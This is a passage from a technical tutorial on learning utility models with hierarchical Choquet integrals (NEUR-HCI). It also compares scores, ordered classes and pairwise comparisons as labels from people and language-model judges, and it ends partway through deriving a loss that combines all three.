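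$$C_\mu(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_{(i)}-a_{(i-1)}\big)\,\mu(S_i),$$

where Sᵢ contains the criteria from position i upwards.

Suppose a car scores 0.2 for price, 0.5 for comfort and 0.9 for safety. All three criteria reach 0.2, and together they have a weight of 1, so this contributes 0.2. Comfort and safety both reach 0.5, which is 0.3 higher, and if that pair has a weight of 0.7, this adds 0.21. Only safety reaches 0.9, which is another 0.4 higher, and with a weight of 0.3 it adds 0.12. The total is 0.53. If every group's weight were the sum of its members' weights, the result would be an ordinary weighted sum.

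With six criteria, 62 groups need a weight. NEUR-HCI uses the **2-additive** form, which allows interactions only between pairs:

$$C(a)=\sum_i w_i a_i+\sum_{i<j}\Big(w^{\wedge}_{ij}\min(a_i,a_j)+w^{\vee}_{ij}\max(a_i,a_j)\Big).$$

All the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. *BACQ* (2024), a project on benchmarks for quantum computers, explains the two extra terms. A weight on the minimum means that two criteria complement each other, so both must be high for a high overall score. A weight on the maximum means that one good value is enough.

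*On the Identifiability of Hierarchical Decision Models* (Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the maximum with a house buyer who would use public transport only to get downtown. For this buyer, living near a station is as good as living downtown, and having both adds nothing. If access to the city and closeness to a large road each count for half of the house's accessibility, its accessibility is 0.5 × road + 0.5 × max(station, downtown).

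The minimum and maximum compare different criteria directly, so 0.5 for price has to mean as much as 0.5 for comfort. Timonin criticised this assumption in the study of hotel reviews. NEUR-HCI learns the marginal utilities together with the weights, so it doesn't impose a common scale in advance.

*Towards the Use of Decision Models (Hierarchy of Choquet Integrals)* (Labreuche, 2024) summarises a fitted model by measuring each criterion's importance as its own weight plus half the weight of every pair term that includes it. This is the criterion's Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among the contributors. In the example with the balanced car, price and comfort each have an importance of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

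### Grouping the criteria

Even a 2-additive model becomes hard to read with a dozen criteria, so NEUR-HCI combines the criteria in stages, following a tree that an expert supplies. For the car, one Choquet integral combines buying price and maintenance cost into an overall price. Another combines doors, passenger capacity and boot size into comfort. A third combines comfort and safety into technical quality, and the last combines price and technical quality into the overall utility.

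Suppose a car has 0.7 for price, 0.5 for comfort and 0.3 for safety, and let technical quality be 0.2 × comfort + 0.4 × safety + 0.4 × the minimum of the two. Technical quality is then 0.34, and if the last stage uses the earlier weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the overall utility is 0.45. Raising safety by 0.2 would increase the overall utility to 0.56, while raising price by the same amount would increase it only to 0.51. A buyer who wonders why the car scores badly can see from the last stage that technical quality is the problem, and from the stage below that the cause is safety.

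The tree also reduces the number of free parameters. With unrestricted Choquet integrals, Bresson and colleagues count 12 instead of 62, and with 2-additive ones, 11 instead of 20. However, the tree limits which interactions the model can represent. It cannot represent an interaction specific to buying price and safety, because it combines them only at the last stage, after each has been merged with other criteria.

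### Constraints built into the network

A utility function should never rate a car lower because one of its attributes has improved. Many learning methods satisfy this requirement only approximately, or only near the training examples. NEUR-HCI satisfies it everywhere, because its parameters cannot take values that would violate it.

Each marginal utility is a weighted sum of logistic curves:

$$u_i(x_i)=\sum_k r_{ik}\,\sigma(\eta_{ik}x_i-\beta_{ik}),\qquad r_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \eta_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k r_{ik}=1.$$

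Every curve in the sum rises with the attribute, so the sum rises too. Because the weights add up to 1, the sum stays between 0 and 1. Several curves can describe a utility that climbs steeply, levels off and climbs again. If a training step makes a weight rᵢₖ or a slope ηᵢₖ negative, the program resets it to zero. For attributes such as price, where less is better, the researchers reverse the sign before training.

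Resetting the Choquet weights in the same way made training unstable, so the researchers used a change of variables instead. The program adjusts a free number z for each weight, converts it to the positive number ln(1 + eᶻ), and divides by the total. For example, free numbers of −1, 0 and 2 become 0.31, 0.69 and 2.13, which give weights of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.68 after division. Ordinary gradient descent can then train all the stages at once.

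The first version could represent only attributes for which more is always better or always worse. It could not represent preferences about the distance from a house to a large road, since both too near and too far are bad. *NN-based Hierarchical Choquet Integrals* (Sebag, 2022) describes later modules for utilities with a single peak or valley, and a switch that uses the data to select the right shape.

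### Three losses for one network

With y for a label between 0 and 1, and w and l for the preferred and the rejected option of a pair, the three losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{classification:}\quad & -\sum\big[y\log U(x)+(1-y)\log(1-U(x))\big]\\
\text{regression:}\quad & \sum\big(y-U(x)\big)^2\\
\text{ranking:}\quad & \sum\max\big(0,\;U(l)-U(w)+\eta\big).
\end{aligned}$$

In classification, y is 1 for a good option and 0 for a bad one. The ranking loss is the hinge loss with a margin of η.

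Two signs are wrong in the published paper. The classification loss is missing its leading minus sign, so minimising it would favour wrong predictions. The ranking loss has −η instead of +η, which would let the rejected option score up to η higher than the preferred one without incurring any loss. The accompanying text makes clear that the margin should favour the preferred option.

The same network's output means something different for each kind of label. After training on classes, a utility of 0.7 is a 70% probability that the car is good. After training on scores, it is a predicted score of 0.7. After training on pairs, it indicates only where the car stands relative to others, even though the model still gives 0 to the worst possible car and 1 to the best.

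A Bradley–Terry loss would need one extra parameter here, a factor that scales the utility differences. Two utilities between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, and F(1) is 73%, so without this factor the model could never predict a majority larger than 73%.

### Results on car evaluation

Bresson and colleagues tested NEUR-HCI on standard datasets with 4 to 15 attributes and 119 to 1,728 examples. They averaged the results over 1,000 random splits, each using 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing. They also tested versions without the tree, without learned marginal utilities (the attributes are instead rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and without either. They compared all versions with a linear or logistic regression and with an unconstrained neural network with one hidden layer.

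On car evaluation, every measure of error fell when the model gained both a tree and learned marginal utilities:

| Measure of error | Linear model | Choquet, no tree, fixed utilities | Choquet, no tree, learned utilities | Full model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cars in the wrong class | 0.110 | 0.059 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0434 | 0.0437 | 0.0264 | 0.0176 | 0.0094 |
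| Share of pairs in the wrong order | 0.0642 | 0.0243 | 0.0099 | 0.0088 | 0.0174 |

The figure of 0.0642 is doubtful because the paper reports exactly the same result, with the same spread of 0.011, for the linear model's ranking of cars by fuel consumption. One of the two may be a copying error. The full model's advantage doesn't depend on this figure, because 0.0088 is also well below the simplest Choquet model's 0.0243.

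The ordinary network was the most accurate on classes and scores, but it misordered twice as many pairs as the full model. Being able to read the model therefore meant losing some accuracy on classes and scores, but much less with the full model than with the linear one.

Car evaluation is an unusually favourable case. The dataset contains every combination of the attribute levels, and its labels come from rules that the decision analysts Marko Bohanec and Vladislav Rajkovič wrote to demonstrate their software. Those rules use the same tree of criteria as NEUR-HCI. The experiment therefore shows that NEUR-HCI can recover a consistent hierarchical rule, but it does not test how well the model fits the judgements of a person buying a car.

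All three rows of the table also come from a single set of labels. The rules sort the cars into four classes: unacceptable, acceptable, good and very good. For classification, the researchers reduced the labels to two classes. For ranking, they formed pairs by preferring the car with the higher label. The scores are presumably the class numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which assumes equal steps between classes. Each step would then be a third of a unit, so the full model's typical error of 0.13 (the square root of 0.0176) is about 0.4 of a step, compared with 0.6 for the linear model.

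We also can't compare one row with another, because a misclassified car, a squared error and a misordered pair are different quantities. The error of 0.0088 for pairs is smaller than the 0.019 for classes, but that doesn't mean the network learned more from pairs. The study shows that one model can accept all three kinds of label. Finding out which kind is best would have required collecting each kind from people and testing the resulting models on the same task.

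### When the tree hurts

The researchers had an expert's tree for only two sources of data, car evaluation and a collection of arguments whose quality three people had judged. On the arguments, the full model misordered 1.4%, 5.7% and 7.7% of the pairs for the three people, compared with 2.0%, 6.5% and 9.4% for the linear model. But with learned utilities, using the tree reduced the error by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

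For most of the other datasets, the researchers made up a tree, which often made the predictions worse. On a dataset of mammograms, the Choquet model with learned utilities misclassified 16.6% of the cases without a tree and 19.1% with one. Logistic regression misclassified 19.6%, so adding a poor tree removed most of the Choquet model's advantage. On ratings of lecturers, for which the researchers could not agree on a tree, the Choquet models did no better than linear regression at predicting scores. Bresson and colleagues conclude that using no tree is better than using an irrelevant one.

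Learned marginal utilities usually helped, again with exceptions. On the journal-ranking task, the version with a tree and fixed utilities misordered 17.1% of the pairs, compared with 18.9% for the full model and 18.0% for the linear one.

A model can also keep interactions manageable without a fixed tree. In *Learning Preference Models with Sparse Interactions of Criteria*, Herin, Perny and Sokolovska learn from the preference data which criteria interact, while keeping the pattern of interactions as simple as possible.

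### Whether the weights can be trusted

An analyst who wants to use a model's weights to explain a recommendation needs to know that another set of weights wouldn't fit equally well. Bresson and colleagues trained the model 100 times on a dataset about computer processors and compared its 21 parameters across the runs. The parameters ranged from −0.013 to 0.169, and none had a standard deviation above 0.011. The large parameters were therefore stable, but the signs of a few small ones were uncertain.

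Artificial data allowed further tests because the true model is known. Sebag reports an experiment with 50 training sets of 300 noisy scores each. At a noise level of 0.1, the typical error on noise-free test examples was about 0.02 for the model with a tree and 0.025 for the one without.

Repeated training cannot prove that the solution is unique, but Bresson and colleagues (2021) prove that when the tree is known and no criterion is useless, two models that give the same utility to every possible option have the same marginal utilities and fuzzy measures. The proof uses extreme options. A car with a perfect price and the worst possible technical quality has an overall utility of μ({price}), so the weights of the last stage can be read from such cars. Varying the price while technical quality stays fixed then determines the price branch, and the same argument applies further down the tree.

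The individual weights in the network are not unique. The minimum and maximum of two numbers add up to their sum, so subtracting 0.1 from the weights of both pair terms and adding 0.1 to each of the two single weights leaves the output unchanged. The 21 parameters in the stability test are therefore a version of the weights with this ambiguity removed.

The tree is often unique too. For example, let criteria 1 and 2 form a branch with value a₄ = (a₁ + min(a₁, a₂))/2, and let the overall utility be (a₃ + min(a₃, a₄))/2. The overall utility is then piecewise linear, with kinks where the two arguments of a minimum are equal. These kinks lie where a₁ = a₂, where a₁ = a₃, and where (a₁ + a₂)/2 = a₃. The last equation has criteria 1 and 2 on the same side, which shows that they share a branch.

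An average of averages can equal a plain average of all the criteria, and a minimum of minima equals a plain minimum, so in these cases you cannot tell from the function how the criteria were grouped. Bresson and colleagues exclude both cases by requiring that interactions connect all the criteria at each stage and that no stage is a pure minimum. They also note that the result fails for networks of Choquet integrals that do not form a tree.

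These theorems assume that we know the utility of every possible option, so they do not apply to noise-free pairwise preferences. Suppose a buyer's overall utility is the lower of the marginal utilities for price and comfort. Squaring both marginal utilities squares the overall utility but leaves every comparison the same, so only scores could distinguish the two models.

### More than two ordered classes

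NEUR-HCI's classification loss handles only two classes, but a Choquet integral can also serve as the utility in an ordered logit. In 2013, Fallah Tehrani and Hüllermeier, in *Ordinal Choquistic Regression*, proposed the model

$$P(\text{class at most }k)=\sigma\big(\gamma(\beta_k-C(x))\big),$$

with thresholds βₖ between 0 and 1. (Their printed formula has C(x) − βₖ, which would put better options in lower classes.) The parameter γ determines how sharply the thresholds divide the classes. If an option's utility is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.7, the option falls below the threshold 73% of the time with γ = 10 and 99% of the time with γ = 50. Replacing the loss in NEUR-HCI with the likelihood of this model would let the network learn from any number of ordered classes.

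Fallah Tehrani and Hüllermeier allowed interactions among any number of criteria, and also tried a version with a penalty on the larger groups. They replaced each attribute value with its rank in the training data instead of learning the marginal utilities. On the car data, now with all four classes, the predicted class was off by 0.11 classes on average, compared with 0.23 for an ordered logit with a weighted sum. The Choquet model was also better on all seven datasets about dyeing polyester. The weighted sum was slightly better on three of the twelve datasets, including one of psychologists' ratings of job applicants (0.31 compared with 0.34 for the version with the penalty). The extra flexibility helps only if the criteria interact and there are enough examples to learn how they do.

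### Uses up to 2026

Some recent projects use the Choquet integral without learning it from labels. *BACQ* combines measurements of quantum computers in a tree, using experts' answers to questions about each stage. *Multi-Dimensional Composite Endpoint Analysis via the Choquet Integral* (2026) combines six measures of a patient's progress in a clinical trial and supplies default weights, including a small negative interaction between two overlapping measures of survival. It then estimates how often a treated patient's total exceeds an untreated patient's, so only the order of the totals matters.

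The integral has also become a component of larger neural networks. *Data Fusion and Contrastive Alignment for Unconstrained IR Molecular Structure Elucidation* (2026) uses it to combine the outputs of several subnetworks that help infer a molecule's structure. The weights there can be any real number, so increasing one input can lower the result. The standard integral guarantees that this won't happen, which makes it attractive in decision analysis.

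*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) keeps the constraints and applies NEUR-HCI's formula to image classification. An existing model first measures how well an image matches each concept in a list, such as "muzzle" or "tail". One layer of Choquet integrals combines the concepts into eight groups, and a second layer combines the groups into a score for each class. The groups emerge during training, so nobody has to supply a tree. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, converting them directly to probabilities made all classes almost equally likely, so the researchers first divided the scores by 0.005.

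CHOQOLATE was the most accurate of the compared methods on two of four datasets and second on the other two. If the classifier relies on a misleading concept, the researchers correct this without retraining by setting every weight involving that concept to zero and rescaling the rest. On two standard tests of such biases, this correction worked about as well as methods that retrain the model or need extra labels.

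## Choosing which labels to collect

Bresson and colleagues made all three kinds of label from a single set of classes, so their results don't show which kind an analyst should ask people for. The best choice depends on how much information each kind of label contains, how much noise people add to it and how long it takes to give.

### Counting error-free labels

With the thresholds at 0.75 and 2.25, A is in one class, B and C are in another, and D and E are in the third. The five labels therefore order 8 of the 10 pairs, all except B and C, and D and E. If 100 options fall into five classes of 20, each class contains 190 unordered pairs. The labels therefore leave 950 of the 4,950 pairs unordered and order the other 4,000.

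A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. There are 100! possible rankings of 100 options, so a full ranking takes log₂(100!), or about 525, bits. A comparison gives at most 1 bit, so no method can guarantee a full ranking with fewer than 525 comparisons. A five-class label gives at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. If each class holds 20 options, the 100 labels together give about 219 bits, and ordering the options within the classes takes at least another 306 comparisons. Sorting the options into classes first could therefore take about 120 fewer answers than comparing alone.

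These figures assume that people use the classes equally often. If 80 of the 100 options are in one class and five are in each of the others, a label gives only 1.1 bits on average, and the labels order just 1,750 pairs.

Error-free scores on a fine enough scale would be better than ordered classes or pairwise preferences, since 100 scores would rank 100 options. The case for collecting the other two depends on the errors people make and the time they take to give each kind of label.

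### Votes on close options

Noisy votes also contain information about distance, most of it in votes on close options, and the standard error shows how large the effect is. If n people compare two options and a share p prefers the first, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). The Bradley–Terry model converts the share into a distance of log(p/(1 − p)), a curve with slope 1/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the distance:

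$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With 100 votes, this is 0.20 for two tied options, 0.21 for D and C, 0.26 for E and D, and 0.75 for E and A. It grows as the votes become more lopsided because each vote then changes the estimated distance more. Going from 50 votes to 51 changes the distance by 0.04, but going from 98 to 99 changes it from 3.9 to 4.6.

If the goal is instead to find out which option is better, close pairs need the most votes. It takes about 43 votes for the majority to favour D over C with 95% probability, whereas a single vote on E and A is right 98% of the time.

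### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured people's errors in both formats. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and randomly assigned the 100 people in each task to score or to compare. In one task, the scorers estimated the ages of ten people in photographs, while the others saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

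In the original paper, people who compared circles by area got 6% of the pairs wrong, against 18% for pairs derived from scores. The figures were 17% and 46% for distances between cities, and 29% and 31% for advertising taglines. Shah and colleagues revised several of these numbers in the extended version a year later, and the revised ones make a weaker case for comparing:

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, from scores | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
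|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

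Comparing still has the lower error in six of the seven tasks, but only the gaps for circles and piano notes are large. With about 50 people per format and 10 to 25 items in most tasks, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" there means the share of answers on which people disagreed. Disagreement is higher than error; for example, two people who each make independent mistakes 19% of the time will disagree 31% of the time.

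Comparing items took less total time than scoring them in every task. But the comparison version showed the same items in pairs, so if each item appeared only once, people who compared gave half as many answers. In that case, a single comparison was faster than a single score only for ages (6.2 seconds against 7.0) and, barely, for piano notes. For spelling, a comparison took longer (about 79 seconds against 66), probably because it required reading two paragraphs.

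Errors also reduce the information counts given earlier. If each option is equally likely beforehand to be the better one, a comparison that is wrong 6% of the time gives about 0.67 bits of information on which is better, while one that is wrong 40% of the time gives about 0.03 bits.

### Why sorted scores are not comparisons

Shah and colleagues conclude from the error rates that comparing two things directly does not give the same result as sorting their scores, because people don't compare things by first scoring each one and then subtracting. Scores are therefore not necessarily as good as direct comparisons. Pairs made by sorting scores cannot contain more information than the scores did, since no calculation on data can add information (the data-processing inequality), but this limit does not apply to comparisons collected directly.

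In the earlier example, sorting by score put D above C 64% of the time. If four fifths of the noise variance in those scores comes from the person's standard drifting between items, showing both answers at once would remove that drift, and the same person would prefer D 79% of the time. Direct comparison also avoids the information lost to rounding, since someone who gives both answers four stars may still be able to say which is better.

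### Noise per label

Even so, a comparison contains at most one bit and a score can contain several, so a lower error rate doesn't settle which format gives better utilities. Shah and colleagues (2014) addressed this with a theorem about the best estimates that anybody could make from each format. Take m options and n labels, spread evenly over the options or over all the pairs. If each score has noise with standard deviation s, the average squared error per option is

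$$\frac{m\,s^2}{n},$$

because each option gets n/m scores. For comparisons under Thurstone's model, with noise v on the difference between two options, the error is a constant times mv²/n. The constant depends on how far apart the utilities are relative to the noise, but not on m or n. Doubling the number of labels halves the error in both formats, so a format that wins in a large study with many options also wins in a smaller one, provided that there are enough labels for the theorem to apply. The noise per label decides.

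The theorem's bounds on the constant are too wide to locate the break-even point. If the utilities lie between −1 and 1 and v is 1, the constant could be anything from 0.00002 to 10,000. Ordinary large-sample theory gives a more precise answer when there are many options and they are close together. The constant is then π/4, or about 0.79, so comparing gives less squared error per label if v is less than 1.13 times s. If a comparison were just the difference between two scores, v would be 1.41 times s, and comparing would give 57% more squared error than scoring. Comparing is therefore worthwhile only if seeing both options together reduces the noise, or if it saves time. Comparisons do even worse when the options are far apart, because near-unanimous votes give little information about distance.

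Shah and colleagues also fitted utilities to the labels of five randomly chosen people per format, and repeated this 100 times. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, scores gave slightly more accurate values (a squared error of 0.350 against 0.358). For piano notes, where comparing had the lower error rate, comparisons gave more accurate values (0.444 against 0.508). Comparisons gave a more accurate order in both tasks.

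They also did far better on city distances, but that result is doubtful. The order from scores had a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of only 0.085. An error rate of 20% would by itself give a tau of about 0.6, and an error rate of 46% would give about 0.08. The tau is 0.085 in both versions of the paper, so it may correspond to the original error rate, which the extended version replaced.

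### The choice of pairs in larger sets

For five answers, comparing them in a chain gave twice the total squared error of spreading the votes evenly over all pairs, and this ratio grows with the number of options. For 100 close options and a fixed number of votes, a chain gives about 34 times the error of the even design. Splitting the options into two groups of 50, with thorough comparisons within each group but only one pair linking them, gives about 14 times the error. Comparing every option with a single reference option gives only twice the error.

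These ratios come from treating each compared pair as an electrical resistor. The resistance between two options in the network is proportional to the variance of their estimated distance, so many parallel routes between them give a more precise estimate than a long chain or a single link. Shah and colleagues proved that the best achievable error follows this pattern when people report the size of each difference. They conjectured that the pattern also holds for plain preferences, and Lee and Courtade later confirmed one direction of the conjecture in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

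Comparing each of the 100 options with ten others chosen at random uses 500 pairs instead of all 4,950, and the error is only about 10 to 15% higher. Shah and colleagues recommend such sparse designs for small samples. They also tried five designs on Mechanical Turk, with 140 people for each of three tasks. Comparing all pairs was the most accurate and the chain was the least accurate, as the theory predicts.

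### When scores and preferences disagree

Scores and pairwise preferences can also conflict for the same pair. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 and pairwise preferences for the same chatbot answers. The scores did not imply the stated preference in 59% of 500 pairs judged by people, or in 58% of 42,000 pairs judged by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo.

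In most of these disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14% of the pairs that people judged and 9% of those that the model judged. These shares are still large, because many of the other pairs were tied in at least one format. When both formats gave a winner, the winners differed in 34% of pairs for people and 38% for the model.

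One group of 13 people gave the scores and another group of 13 gave the preferences, so some of the human disagreement is between people, and the result doesn't show that individuals contradict themselves. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both kinds of label, so its result doesn't have this problem. Some annotators' explanations suggest that the format also changes what people pay attention to. In one example, the annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while those who scored it marked it down for its density.

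The disagreement carried over to systems built on the labels. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on the labelling model's scores and another on its preferences, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference chatbot, the preference-trained model raised the win rate by 11 percentage points and the score-trained model by 5. When people scored the answers, the gains were 4 points for the preference-trained model and 5 for the score-trained model. Each evaluation format thus favoured the reward model trained in that format. It is safer to evaluate in the format closest to the eventual use, or in both.

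### Experts who did both

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same fifteen experts both score and compare paintings. The experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, judged 150 paintings on five aspects such as composition and brush technique. The rankings from their comparisons agreed more closely than those from their scores. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparing and 0.697 for scoring. The advantage of comparing tended to be larger for more subjective aspects.

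The experts gave 45,900 preferences and only 3,750 scores, so some of this advantage could come from averaging over more labels, but Zhao and colleagues report that it persisted when they equalised the numbers. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because five experts can share a bias. Their results also support the point about sparse designs. In a test on substitute data, a ranking from half of all possible pairs within each kind of painting correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all pairs.

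*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger advantage for comparisons. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers either compared two answers or scored one with a detailed marking scheme. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparing and 0.150 for scoring. Comparing also took less than half the time.

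The gap between the two methods was much smaller for individual judgements. A comparison favoured the better answer 67% of the time, and the marks did so 54% of the time. Each pair got about 17 comparisons, and a majority of 17 such votes is right about 93% of the time, so a modest advantage per label became a large one in the final ranking. The marking scheme also differs from a plain score because it adds up points for many specific items, and it may miss qualities that its writers did not list. The study is good evidence against that kind of scheme for legal work, but it does not show how the lawyers would have done with a single overall score.

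Two small studies help explain why comparing items instead of scoring them saves more time in some tasks than in others. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five people judged pictures, which are quick to take in. They took 25 to 29 seconds to score one and 8 to 14 seconds to compare two. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions fitted images. Comparing roughly doubled the reading, so it saved less time. For answers that run to several pages, comparing could easily take longer than scoring.

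### Language models as judges

Language models now give many of the labels, which takes computing rather than human patience. The main problem with their scores is that they use few distinct values. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 different numbers. On 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, the scores tied 59.8% of the time, while direct comparisons tied 3.9% of the time. On a scale where choosing at random is 0% and always choosing the better answer is 100%, choosing by score reached 21% and choosing by direct comparison reached 61%.

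When GPT-5 gave two answers the same score but the reference labels ranked one higher, it nearly always picked a winner if asked to compare them directly, and it was right 78.5% of the time. But choosing among four answers takes four scores or six comparisons. After accounting for the amount of text processed, Landesberg found that comparing all pairs did worse than scoring, both for a smaller model and in a pilot with GPT-5.

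The choice of judge can matter more than the format. Among five models that gave only scores, the result on 500 prompts ranged from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 conference submissions from their abstracts, either by scoring each one from 1 to 10 or by comparing pairs. The Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game, turned the comparisons into utilities. The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations with the human reviewers' scores of 0.422 for scoring and 0.410 for comparing. With a pass mark of 6, however, scoring rejected only 4% of the papers that the reviewers had placed below that mark, while comparing rejected 66%.

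The difference came mostly from how the numbers were spread over the scale. GPT-4o-mini put 97% of its scores between 6 and 8, whereas the researchers had stretched the Elo ratings to fill the whole scale. They then moved each method's pass mark so that it rejected the same share of all 11,513 submissions as the reviewers had. Scoring now agreed with the reviewers slightly better than comparing did, and it used 24% as many calls to the model. Neither method was good enough to use, since rejecting every paper would have been right more often.

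These results are compatible with Landesberg's. The 232 papers covered nearly the whole range of quality, so even coarse scores could separate many of them, and a new pass mark fixed the rest of the problem. Moving a pass mark cannot separate two answers with the same score. If the task had been to pick the best 20 papers, ties would have been a problem there too, since 87 papers shared the top score.

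Huang and Zhou also tried a Swiss tournament, which repeatedly pairs papers with similar records. The rank correlation was only 0.08, even though close pairs should be informative, possibly because each paper's final score was just its record of wins, ties and losses, with no correction for the strength of its opponents. An analyst who selects close pairs should fit a utility model to the results rather than count wins.

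Comparisons by language models have two further weaknesses. First, they are more easily swayed by features that appeal to the judge without improving the answer. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), adding such features reversed about 35% of a judge's preferences but changed only 9% of the verdicts based on scores. Second, a judge forced to choose between nearly equal answers will often choose arbitrarily. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged the same 29 comparisons 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority verdict, and for more than a quarter of the questions the share was above 20%. The models' average scores for the competing answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10.

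Repeating the question helps with the second weakness. On average, the majority answer from 11 repeats had a 95% probability of matching the majority answer from 50. Repetition does not remove a bias that is present every time. One of the two models favoured whichever answer came first in 21 of the 29 questions, and rewording the prompt changed a quarter of the majority verdicts that Yagubyan tested.

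### Running a pilot

The better format depends on the task, the people and the length of the options, so it makes sense to try both on a small scale first. Shah and colleagues recommend running this trial on items with known answers.

1. Drop any format that cannot serve the purpose. If the model must say whether an option is good enough, plain preferences among the options won't do.
2. Gather options of known quality that are about as close together as the real ones. Easy pairs make every format look good. If nothing has a known answer, make versions of different quality, as Yang and colleagues did.
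3. Assign people to the formats at random, vary the order of presentation, and record the time per label, including reading. With a language model, record the cost instead, repeat some questions, and swap the order of the options.
4. Estimate the noise. For scores, it is the standard deviation of the errors that remain after correcting for each rater's use of the scale. For comparisons, it follows from how often people choose the better option. If they do so 80% of the time when two options are 1 unit apart, Thurstone's model puts the noise on the difference at 1.19.
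5. Multiply the squared noise by the time per label, and for comparisons multiply by 0.79 as well. The format with the lower result gives more accurate utilities for the same money, provided that the options are numerous and close together.

Suppose scores have a noise of 1.0 and take 20 seconds each, while comparisons have a noise of 1.1 and take 15 seconds each. The results are 20 for scores and about 14 for comparisons, so comparisons are better. If the options were long texts and each comparison took 25 seconds, the result for comparisons would rise to about 24, and scores would be better.

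This shortcut does not cover ordered classes or widely spaced options. For those, the analyst can spend the same number of labeling minutes on each kind of label, fit the utility model to each set, and see which fitted model predicts the known answers best. If only the order of the options matters, the analyst should compare the share of pairs each model puts in the wrong order.

A pilot can be small if the formats' error rates differ a lot. About 130 answers per format are usually enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 6% and 17% for circles. Detecting the difference between 17% and 20% takes about 2,600 answers per format, more than many projects collect. When the error rates are that close, the analyst can choose the format that takes less time.

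## Combining the kinds of label and checking the result

Many projects have more than one kind of label. A company may have years of star ratings and a recent batch of comparisons. Another may collect both on purpose, because scores and classes establish what level is acceptable and comparisons rank options that share a score. Either company can fit a single utility function to all of its labels at once.

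### One loss for all the labels

If the errors in different labels are independent, the likelihood of all the labels is a product, and the loss is a sum with one part for each kind:

$$\begin{aligned}
L=\;&\sum_i\left[\frac{(s_i-\beta-\alpha u(x_i))^2}{2v^2}+\log v\right]\\
&-\sum_j\log\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\zeta_{y_j}-u(x_j)}{\tau}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{\zeta_{y_j-1}-u(x_j)}{\tau}\right)\right]\\
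&-\sum_m\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{u(w_m)-u(l_m)}{\kappa}\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is squared error on the scores, with an offset β and a slope α that convert utility into rating points. The second is the ordered logit loss, where yⱼ is the class label of option xⱼ. The third is the Bradley–Terry loss. The noise levels v, τ and κ determine how much each label counts. For instance, doubling v divides the weight of every score by four.

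These parameters cannot all be free, because changes in β, α, τ and κ can cancel any shift or stretch of the utilities and thresholds. The simplest remedy is to set α = 1 and β = 0, so that one unit of utility is one rating point. The scores then determine the distances between utilities, and the votes determine κ, their noise level. For example, κ is 1 if answers one point apart split the votes 73 to 27, and 2 if they split them 62 to 38.

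Estimating v takes more care because a flexible model can reproduce every training score exactly, and the likelihood then grows without limit as v approaches zero. It is safer to estimate v from repeated ratings of the same option or from held-out scores.

Machine-learning code often sets the weights by accident. Adding plain squared error to the logistic loss assumes that v is about 0.71, the value at which 1/(2v²) equals 1. Averaging each loss over its own dataset also multiplies the weight of a preference relative to a score by 100 if there are 10,000 scores and 100 preferences.

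### Two answers with the same score

Suppose raters give two answers a 3 each, and one person then prefers the first. The scores alone give an estimated utility gap of 0. The preference alone gives no finite estimate because it is a unanimous vote of one, but small gaps remain plausible. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* shows this by plotting the likelihood for unanimous votes of 5, 10 and 30 people. A small gap is more plausible when there are fewer votes.

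Now combine the labels, with v = 1 and κ = 1. By symmetry, the best utilities are 3 + d/2 and 3 − d/2, where d is the gap. Each misses its score by d/2, so the loss is

$$L(d)=\frac{d^2}{4}+\log(1+e^{-d}),$$

and its slope is zero when

$$\frac{d}{2}=\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}.$$

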